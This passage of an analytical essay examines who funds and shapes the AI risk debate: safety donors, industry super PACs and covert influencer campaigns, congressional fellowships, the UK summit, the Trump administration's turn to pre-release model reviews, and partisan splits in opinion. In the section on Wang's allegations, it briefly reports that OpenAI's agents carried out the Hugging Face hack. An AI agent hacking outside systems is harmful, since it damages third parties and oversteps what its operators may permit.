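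As evidence that the money had worked, Sacks cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* contains the same figures, along with 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. It also reports that the American figure had risen four percentage points since 2022. The pause letter and the extinction statement both appeared in that period, so if donors were paying to frighten Americans, this poll gives no sign that they succeeded.

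Weiss-Blatt's newsletter supports the same conclusion. A summary in Reletter's *AI PANIC* refers to years of "human extinction" narratives that "failed to resonate with the public". If those narratives didn't resonate, they can't explain why the public distrusts AI.

Open Philanthropy told Roytburg that much of its work promotes scientific progress, that AI has enormous potential, and that leaders across the political spectrum share its view that the risks are unprecedented. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, objected that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the fears the billionaires fund. His point was stronger in 2025 than in the autumn of 2026, when most Americans polled said they were worried about human survival.

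Adelstein also said that wealthy people taking a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it". He is right, since research can be correct whoever pays for it. But agreement between people is weaker evidence when they share a funder, just as it is when they share friends and blogs, as Coxon's colleagues did.

### Shared jobs and donors

On 29 October 2026 the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper that Peter Thiel co-founded and Sacks once edited, published a more specific charge in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. Wang (2026) alleged a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government-mandated slowdown. He claimed that effective altruists exploited the Hugging Face hack, the July letter from AI company employees and Coxon's resignation.

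Wang looked into the connections of two nonprofits that had helped to organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an EA Forum account since 2015 and was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from Public First, a group funded mainly by Anthropic. Wang adds that two members of Congress who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the hack had both taken donations from Anthropic.

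Wang found many of these connections in public profiles, donation records and Encode's own list of supporters. They are good evidence of a network but poor evidence of premeditation. OpenAI's agents carried out the hack, and effective altruists could not have arranged its timing. Campaigners of every kind prepare for events that might help their cause. Messages in which these people agreed on a plan before July would support the charge, but a shared employer or donor doesn't. Some of the links are also weak. For example, Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes technological progress and would be an unlikely place to recruit people who want to slow it down.

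A film review contains better evidence of payment for persuasion. In *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, Weiss-Blatt (2026) points out that the Center for Humane Technology, whose co-founder has a leading role in the documentary, received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute. The grant's stated purpose included "messaging cohesion" among people concerned with existential risk, so the funder was openly paying for different groups to say similar things. In an earlier article, Weiss-Blatt makes an exception for the protest group Stop AI, which she describes as a loose band of volunteers without rich backers.

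Donors also pay some of the people who report on AI. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows at organisations such as Bloomberg, the *Guardian* and NBC News and pays their salaries, with money from Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and two other funders close to effective altruism. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* describes this as a way to get sympathetic reporters into newsrooms. Editors still decide what to publish, but a newsroom with an extra AI reporter will probably run more stories about AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute and another campaign group, ControlAI, also pay online creators.

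### Campaigns for the industry

The AI industry's supporters have spent heavily too. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Much of the spending pays for ordinary campaign advertising. Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. One advertisement praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Slogans like these may help decide who sits in Congress but are unlikely to change anyone's views on AI.

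Voters can't always find out where the money went. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that the super PAC had routed over $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this breaks disclosure rules. Leading the Future didn't respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

Its advocacy arm, Build American AI, advertised for supporters and then described more than 500,000 of them as "grassroots". The advertisements cost between $500,000 and $600,000, or about a dollar a name, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Those who signed up may well have been sincere, but "grassroots" misleadingly suggests that they organised themselves.

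Other campaigns involved outright deception, and much of what is known about them comes from Model Republic, a publication that belongs to the Midas Project. The Midas Project campaigns against AI companies' conduct, so Model Republic is not a neutral source. One reader also complained that its "About" page named no author, though the publication does share much of its evidence.

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, received an interview request from a "Michael Chen" at a news site called The Wire by Acutus. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Tyler Johnston wrote that he could find no such reporter. A detection program classed 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and three as human-written. Such programs make mistakes, but Johnston also found a "Generate Story Draft" button and settings for an "AI interviewer" in the site's public code. A Harvard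 professor had answered the site's questions, believing that independent journalists ran it. One Acutus article attacked John Sherman, who campaigns about the risk of extinction from AI, and reported that Acutus had asked his video firm's clients whether they would keep working with him.

Johnston linked Acutus to the super PAC Leading the Future through a chain of business relationships. The head of the public relations firm Novus had promoted Acutus articles. Novus listed the consultancy Targeted Victory as a client, and Targeted Victory's chief executive co-founded the super PAC. Johnston qualified his conclusion with "If I'm right". Tom's Hardware and Futurism's *Pressing Matter* repeated the findings, though *Pressing Matter* called the link "not a smoking gun".

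The super PAC's reply is stronger confirmation. In a statement quoted by Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry, Leading the Future said that it had not known about Acutus, that a third-party vendor had apparently used the site "without our knowledge", and that it had dismissed the vendor. So a contractor probably did use Acutus, but whether anyone at the super PAC asked for this is unknown. By August the site had published nothing since the exposure, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

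In June 2026 Johnston and the journalist Taylor Lorenz connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts, "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer", that appeared to be on opposite sides. "John Doomer" posed as someone terrified of AI. Two weeks before the attack on Sam Altman's house, that account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". People associated with the super PAC later blamed that kind of language for the attack.

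The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* adds that people affiliated with the super PAC, including one of its leaders, were almost the only ones to share the network's posts. The Tech Oversight Project is a campaign group as well, and people can share posts they did not commission. OpenAI told *Wired* that it had not funded or otherwise supported Leading the Future or Build American AI, and it says Brockman donated personally. Obsolete replies that congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's wishes as OpenAI's.

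Lorenz had already reported in *Wired* in May that marketing agencies were offering influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from Chinese AI. An agency working for Build American AI had approached her. The evidence for this covert campaign is stronger than for the others because it comes from an established magazine with no stake in the dispute.

In November, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 X accounts that had probably taken money to promote mostly pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers". The links in their posts redirected through a tracking address, and many of the resulting article links included a tag naming the marketing firm Urban Legend. In its 2023 terms, the firm promised creators a fee for each click, sign-up or donation. Only one post disclosed that it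 was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Urban Legend declined to comment.

It is harder to tell who paid the firm. Several campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", so OpenAI's allies are unlikely to have paid for those. Others promoted articles by Jordan Schachtel, an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in Schachtel's newsletter, The Dossier, makes a similar accusation against the safety movement. It says two people from the Center for AI Safety set up the advocacy group Humans First without publicizing their day jobs. If that is true, it deserves the same criticism as Build American AI's "grassroots" list.

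Foreign governments may also be involved. OpenAI reports in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* that it banned two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably based in China, that had produced material for covert campaigns about American AI policy. OpenAI has a stake in the subject, but it also called the debate itself legitimate.

### Disclosure and belief

People call almost any paid activity they dislike "astroturf." Cases are easier to tell apart by asking whether the audience can find out who paid and whether the speaker believes the message.

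| Activity | Can the audience find out who paid? | Does the speaker believe it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funded research | Usually | Usually | Open Philanthropy's safety grants |
| Open advocacy | Yes | Usually | Encode's help with the July letter |
| Coordinated publicity | Sometimes | Often | Coxon's interviews, if a firm booked them |
| Astroturfing | No | Sometimes | Influencers' undisclosed paid posts |
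| Impersonating an opponent | No | No | "John Doomer", if Johnston and Lorenz are right |

It is much easier to check whether people disclosed a payment than whether they believe what they say. An influencer may sincerely dislike doomers and still mislead followers by hiding that they were paid. Sincerity also doesn't guarantee independence, because a foundation can choose to fund only people who already agree with it, without asking any of them to lie.

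### Manufactured doubt

Tobacco companies are the best-known case of an industry paying for a message it had reason to think false. In 1954 they placed "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, disputing the evidence on cancer and promising to fund research. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson explained the strategy in a 1969 memo: "Doubt is our product." In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that some of the scientists who had worked with the tobacco industry later disputed the evidence about acid rain and global warming.

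Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017) tested ExxonMobil's sincerity by comparing its documents from 1977 to 2014. The company accepted that people were warming the planet in about 80% of its internal documents, but expressed doubt about this in 81% of its paid newspaper editorials.

Nobody has produced anything similar about the donors who fund AI safety. Rationalists warned about AI on obscure forums for years before the public was listening, and Coxon complained that executives sounded more worried in private than in public. Some donors do have financial interests. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, which critics accuse of seeking regulation that would favour it, but both men were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed.

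Sacks misread Weiss-Blatt's billion in the same way that some newspapers misread a total from research on climate change. Robert Brulle (2014) calculated that 91 American organisations opposed to climate action had a combined income of about $900 million a year, and the newspapers reported this as the amount spent on denying climate change. But many of the organisations were conservative think tanks that also worked on other issues, and Brulle couldn't tell how much they had spent on climate.

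In *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, warned that companies might promote scepticism about superintelligence to avoid regulation, as tobacco and oil companies had promoted doubt about the harms of their products. He thought they would probably succeed, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet and so can't be examined to settle the question, and because they could quote plenty of honest sceptics. He stressed that most of the scepticism at the time seemed sincere.

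Baum correctly predicted that the industry would spend money to influence the debate, but he was less accurate about how it would spend it. Its 2026 campaigns mostly promoted friendly candidates, warned about China or attacked critics personally. Companies raising money to build superintelligence can hardly pay people to say it is impossible. The uncertainty Baum described would also help anyone who wanted to manufacture alarm.

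### Evidence that money changed minds

Covert persuasion can work in an experiment. Charles Cho and colleagues (2011) had people read websites about global warming, some from real grassroots groups and others imitating the fake groups that companies sponsor. Those who read the fake ones became less certain about the causes of warming. But in real campaigns, people can ignore what they are sent. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that advertising and canvassing had no effect on average on which candidate people chose in a general election.

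Acutus probably changed few minds, since Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to it. Even large, visible spending can have unintended effects. Leading the Future and Public First together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written an AI regulation bill and was running for Congress. Bores lost his primary in June but told The Intercept that the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by October Leading the Future had disclosed a quarter without new donations, while safety groups had become a major source of campaign money.

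To show that funding changed public opinion, researchers would need to compare people who were exposed to a campaign with similar people who weren't. A sponsor could run its advertisements in randomly chosen towns and survey residents of those towns and others before and after. For the Tarbell fellowships, researchers could compare a newsroom's coverage before and after a fellow arrived with coverage at newsrooms that applied for a fellow but didn't get one. They would also need to measure whether readers' opinions changed.

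Timing is a rougher guide to whether donors' money caused the alarm. Donors had been paying for work on AI risk for about a decade by 2026, yet participants in Engagious's focus groups thought an AI catastrophe was far-fetched until they heard about the Hugging Face hack. The money may still have had a slower effect by funding programmes that steered people into AI safety careers. Without those programmes, fewer people inside AI companies might have been ready to say that the hack frightened them.

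## How labels entered government, and whether opinion has split by party

Some of the donors who funded AI safety careers also paid for people to work in government. Members of a legislator's staff get some of the legislator's attention every day, whereas a campaign has to compete for it.

### Fellows in Washington

Congressional offices have small budgets and few employees who understand AI. Under a 1970 law, a nonprofit may pay the salary of someone who works temporarily in such an office. The Horizon Institute for Public Service uses this law to place technology specialists, called fellows, in Congress and federal agencies. According to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million. Good Ventures, another foundation run by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, gave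 $11.8 million in 2023.

*Politico* criticised the arrangement that October, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised its findings for *Fortune* in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Senator Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation, a Democrat and two Republicans, each had a fellow. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license AI developers, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies immediately.

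Horizon publishes profiles of its fellows, so Lazzaro went too far in calling this influence covert, but few voters would know that a foundation was paying a senator's adviser. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, told the Washington Examiner that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". That description fits someone who has just left OpenAI better than a specialist paid by a foundation, although Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic.

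Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen applicants for ideology and leaves each fellow's work to the host office. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments. The institute has also placed nine fellows with Republicans and six with Democrats, so it has not treated AI as one party's issue.

Nobody has measured how much the Horizon fellows changed policy. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had a fellow in his office when he introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Many effective altruists want to keep such chips from China, but so do many Republicans with no ties to effective altruism. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill.

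The evidence is more direct for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government. Its head was Jason Matheny, who in 2007 had tried to explain why so few people worked on the risk of human extinction. At an internal meeting in October 2023, he told colleagues that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and an executive action that the White House was about to announce. The head of a think tank has reason to exaggerate its influence, but probably less when speaking to colleagues than to donors or the press.

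Five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, far more than Horizon received. The sums aren't quite comparable, because a Horizon fellow may decide whether a lobbyist gets a meeting.

### The British summit

In Britain the argument reached the prime minister directly, although politicians there had not taken it very seriously before. In 2018 a House of Lords committee considered superintelligence and concluded that the real risks of AI were "far more mundane". As late as March 2023, Rishi Sunak's government wrote that it would be "premature" to regulate the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how the government's position changed over the next eight months.

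In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), after they had talked about the economy, Sunak surprised them by asking about the dangers of AI and why they had signed the extinction statement. He also persuaded each of them to let British officials test new models before release.

Sunak then assigned testing to a taskforce he had set up mainly to help Britain build and adopt AI. Its new leader, the investor Ian Hogarth, had signed the pause letter. In November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It had £100 million of public money and about ten times the budget of its American counterpart.

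The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) attributes the summit's focus on extinction to the combined influence of big technology companies and effective altruism. The same group's investigation of the taskforce, published in Byline Times (2023), found that some members were effective altruists. The executives had access that Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff, whom police arrested because of false facial recognition matches, would not have had. But accounts differ on who was persuading whom. Ritchie and colleagues write that the executives argued for a British-led summit at the May meeting, while TIME's sources say Sunak raised the risks himself and invited the executives to a summit he was already planning. Ritchie and colleagues are not distant observers either, since they work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Nick Bostrom's institute at Oxford.

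After the meeting, British officials asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained network, and the companies refused. The officials dropped the request because they needed the companies' goodwill to test anything at all.

CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* agrees that the summit gave priority to long-term risks, but calls it a substantive contribution to international governance. Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also defends the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. China and the United States both signed the summit's declaration, which named cyberattacks and biotechnology as particular concerns. Sunak had taken up the campaigners' subject and brought in some of their people, but he had not adopted their demand for new law. He said Britain's answer was "not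 to rush to regulate".

### From the manifesto to the White House

Some of the investors who had been making accelerationist arguments joined the American government in January 2025. President Trump put the venture capitalist David Sacks in charge of AI policy, and Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Marc Andreessen's firm, became a senior adviser. Both kept posting on X, where accelerationists gathered. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander, from the other side of the debate, helped write.

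Vance had set out the administration's position that February, at the Paris summit that followed Bletchley. According to *Read*, The Spectator's transcript, he said he had not come to discuss AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", and that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Adamson and Madhani (2025) reported for the Associated Press that he warned "excessive regulation" could cripple the industry. He also suggested that companies asking for rules might want to crush their competitors.

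That last suggestion is Andreessen's "Baptists and bootleggers" argument from 2023. Like "doomer", "hand-wringing" describes people's temperament and leaves out their reasons. Vance qualified his remarks by saying that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*), but the qualification got much less attention than the insult.

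Officials had already begun to act on this view. On his first day in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order, which had required developers of the most advanced models to give the government their safety test results. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Its staff continued to test models when companies volunteered them.

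### "Fear-mongering"

On 14 October 2025 Sacks applied the bootlegger argument to Anthropic. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had written on X that AI was a "real and mysterious creature", according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). Sacks replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also said the company was "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups, according to Pietsch's *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025).

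The exchange soon became partisan. Reid Hoffman, an investor and prominent Democratic donor whose firm had put money into Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". Sacks called Hoffman the leading funder of "dirty tricks against President Trump". Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Krishnan joined in, describing an "AI safety industrial complex" that had traditionally sided with the left. Even readers who knew nothing about AI could tell from these statements which side loyal Republicans were expected to take.

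Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to undo this in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He said AI should be a matter of "policy over politics", praised Vance and listed the company's government contracts. He also answered the charge about startups. Anthropic had supported SB 53, a Californian law that makes large developers publish their safety procedures, but he pointed out that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

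The exemption is good evidence that Anthropic wasn't using this law to keep out startups. The law could still give it an advantage over other large companies, which might find the same procedures more of a burden. Sacks's claim about the states is weaker. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The count overstates the opposition, because even Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. Still, one company could hardly have organised the opposition from governors, child-safety groups and Republican senators that defeated the ban.

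The administration kept trying to stop state laws. In spring 2026, officials pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop their safety and transparency bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Republicans were on both sides, so the dispute did not yet split neatly by party.

### Mythos

Relations with Anthropic worsened before the policy changed. The company would not agree to "all lawful use" of its models by the Pentagon, and in February 2026 the administration blacklisted it. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2026), Amodei said, "We are patriotic Americans," and that crossing the company's red lines would be contrary to American values.

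In April Anthropic let a small number of companies use Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Officials decided it was a national security risk and opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from about 50 companies to 120. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency used the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products. Some officials were still trying to remove Anthropic's models from government while others were trying to get more of them. By early May the White House was discussing a formal review of new models before release, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to give CAISI early access to theirs.

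| Date | What the administration did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order on safety testing. |
| February 2025 | Vance dismisses "hand-wringing about safety". |
| October 2025 | Sacks accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering". |
| February 2026 | Trump and Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, blacklist Anthropic. |
| May 2026 | Officials discuss reviewing models before release. |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order for voluntary 30-day reviews. |
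| October 2026 | Companies work under an unpublished federal framework. |

Sacks had left his post that spring but still had influence. Trump was supposed to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The draft had asked for 90 days with each model, according to Tom's Hardware. The order Trump signed on 2 June asks for up to 30, and only for models that exceed a threshold on a classified test. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter period and kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it compulsory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

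PPC Land (2026) says the order closely resembles the Biden rule that Trump had revoked 17 months earlier. Biden's rule was mandatory but required companies only to report their own tests, whereas Trump's order asks them to hand over the model. CAISI, the former safety institute, also does part of the work, and Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces its testing to the Biden administration.

Companies soon found that they could not ignore the "voluntary" arrangement. By late June, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown worse than anything Biden had proposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that some of them longed for Biden-style regulation. That October, Conner (2026) called the arrangement "de facto"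 licensing in *The Many Open Questions*. The government had not published its framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered. By then the label "decel" had changed targets completely, and 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* had applied it to Trump.

### Events or arguments?

For more than a year, officials had known the arguments for testing AI, and they had mocked them. They changed course within weeks of seeing what Mythos could do, and no new argument appeared in those weeks to explain the change. CIO Dive also connects the June order to fears about the model's ability to find vulnerabilities. Similarly, in Engagious's focus groups that summer, the Hugging Face hack alarmed conservatives who had dismissed famous people's warnings.

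The officials came to believe that criminals or foreign governments could use AI to break into important computers, a much narrower claim than the rationalists' case. The National Security Agency could check this itself by running the model, and did not have to believe that a machine would ever seek power. Nobody could have given the agency a comparable demonstration that AI could cause extinction.

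Earlier arguments still influenced what the government did. The political scientist John Kingdon proposed in 1984 that policies change when a pressing problem, a favourable political mood and an available solution coincide, and that the solution has often existed for years. Pre-release testing was already available in 2026. Britain had been doing it since 2023, CAISI had the staff, and companies had already signed agreements. If people had not argued for such testing when it seemed unnecessary, officials frightened by Mythos would have had to invent it in a few weeks.

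Sacks had also just left his job that spring, and data centres were becoming unpopular with Trump's own voters. The quarrel with Anthropic gave officials another reason to want control. Adam Thierer, who opposes most AI regulation, saw a "vibe shift" in which the priority had become "first and foremost taking down Anthropic", according to R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). A wish to punish Anthropic could explain restrictions on Mythos, but it is a poor explanation for reviewing Google's and Microsoft's models too.

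A government can also change its policy without persuading everyone. Sacks had seen the same evidence as his former colleagues and still worked to weaken the order. In September, after Jacob Coxon's resignation, he again described warnings of catastrophe as regulatory capture.

### The bill and the midterms

The most ambitious proposal in Congress came from the left. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with the Democrats, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI and create a federal department for AI. In November the magazine *Reason* objected that the bill's definitions would cover existing systems (*Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*). By then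 Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. The larger bill had not become law by early December, when Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, according to *Newsweek*.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale notes that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. It expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* says AI decided few contests apart from some local races and ballot measures. It also says the industry's campaign groups did badly and groups favouring safety did well.

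But groups that back likely winners look successful whatever they spend, and a large swing to one party makes their effect especially hard to see. According to Transformer, strong AI legislation is now much more likely, although Trump would still have to sign it. Democratic leaders will now have many more chances to speak about AI, and research on climate change gives some idea of how Republican voters might respond.

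### Cultural cognition

In 1997 Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell the pollster Gallup that the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 they differed by more than 30 percentage points, even though the scientific evidence had become stronger.

The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues attribute such gaps to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risk that fit the values of one's group. People who value free enterprise, for example, have a reason to doubt a danger that seems to call for restrictions on business. One person's opinion about the climate also has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with friends about it can do that person a lot of harm.

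Kahan and his colleagues measure values on two scales. The first, from hierarchical to egalitarian, measures how far people accept differences in rank and authority. The second, from individualist to communitarian, measures how much they think society should do for its members. In a study published in 2011, they described a fictional climate scientist with excellent credentials to 1,500 Americans and asked whether he was a trustworthy expert. Some participants read that he considered global warming a serious danger, and others read that he thought the evidence was too weak to say so.

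When the scientist warned of danger, 88% of egalitarian communitarians accepted him as an expert but only 23% of hierarchical individualists did. When he played the danger down, the figures were 47% and 86%. His credentials were the same in both versions, so participants were judging his expertise by his conclusion.

Better education doesn't necessarily reduce disagreement about risk. In a 2012 study of 1,540 Americans, Kahan and his colleagues found that the two cultural groups were further apart on climate risk among people who knew more science and were better with numbers. Their 2009 experiment on nanotechnology is a closer comparison to AI, because most participants knew little about the subject. The groups hardly differed at first, but their views diverged among people who read balanced information about risks and benefits.

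James Druckman and Mary McGrath (2019) point out that such results don't prove people are protecting their identity. Someone who wants the right answer will also rely on sources they trust, and people with different values trust different sources. The two explanations predict much the same survey answers but suggest different remedies, because a trusted messenger should persuade people who want to be accurate but may do little for people who mainly want to stay loyal to their group.

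It is also hard to derive a prediction about AI from the theory. Safety rules restrict companies, which should make individualists doubt the danger. But AI also threatens jobs, family life and religious ideas about what makes humans special, all of which hierarchical people might want to protect. The theory would be more useful if it could predict which of these meanings people will notice.

### Party cues

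Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think politicians supply much of that meaning. A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders about what supporters should think. People can follow their own party's leaders or react against the other party's.

In *Party Cues in the News* (2021), Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 and quarterly from 2001 to 2014. They used software to track what politicians, scientists and organised sceptics said about the climate in the news over the same period. Scepticism rose and fell with politicians' messages, especially those of Democrats. When Democrats spoke up for climate action, Republican voters became more sceptical. Because something else might have affected both the news and the polls, Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment with 3,000 Americans to check that such messages could change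 opinion.

The result is awkward for campaigners because a Democrat who persuades Democrats may also put off Republicans. It also suggests that a party's voters can change their views before its leaders agree on a position.

Partisan cues about AI were mixed in 2026. Sanders and Casar wanted a ban, and Krishnan had linked the safety movement to the left, but two Republicans, Cruz and Anna Paulina Luna, had reacted to Coxon's resignation with alarm. Trump had changed his position so much that a loyal supporter could have found a cue for either side. Cues about climate change were similarly mixed as late as 2008, when the Republican presidential candidate, John McCain, supported a limit on carbon emissions and Newt Gingrich appeared beside Nancy Pelosi in an advertisement calling for action.

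### Newspapers and polls

News outlets with different politics already emphasise different risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyses articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that described negative effects of AI. A language model sorted the effects into seven categories, and an article could appear in more than one. The paper then compares the categories for 7,893 articles from 69 American outlets with ratings of each outlet's politics by the website Media Bias Fact Check.

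| Risk covered | Left-wing outlets | Right-wing outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 36.7% | 25.7% |
| Malicious use | 36.2% | 43.1% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 24.9% | 36.1% |
| Misinformation | 21.6% | 20.8% |

Right-wing outlets covered discrimination more than left-wing ones did. They complained that Google's Gemini had drawn America's founding fathers as people of colour, or that ChatGPT was biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down Black applicants and on Woodruff's arrest. Both sides worried about "AI bias", but they would have wanted very different laws to deal with it.

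The examples about extinction do not fit the idea that it is a left-wing worry. In stories about unsafe systems, right-wing outlets wrote about AI that might "annihilate" humankind, while left-wing outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards broke easily. Allaham and colleagues give these only as illustrations, without counting similar stories. Only 5.8% of the American articles, about 460, came from outlets rated as right-wing, and the researchers could collect only free articles. Outlets slightly right of centre covered economic and environmental harm more than any other group (40.2%), so coverage does not change steadily from left to right. The sample also ends before Trump returned to office.

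The public had not split by party over AI in 2025. In a Pew survey that June, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. A few years earlier, Republicans had been more worried than Democrats. Gallup found that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted rules for AI safety even if the rules slowed development, a small gap compared with the one on climate change.

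The parties differed more about who should regulate AI. Pew found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate it effectively. The gap probably reflects who was president, in which case it could reverse after an election.

These surveys came before Coxon's resignation, the Sanders and Casar bill and the midterms. Republicans and Democrats also agreed about global warming until politicians had argued over it for several years. To test whether opinion on AI is starting to split in the same way, pollsters could describe one AI proposal to everyone and randomly attribute it to Sanders, to Cruz or to nobody. If Republicans like the proposal less with Sanders's name on it than with no name, that would be the same kind of backlash that Merkley and Stecula found on climate.
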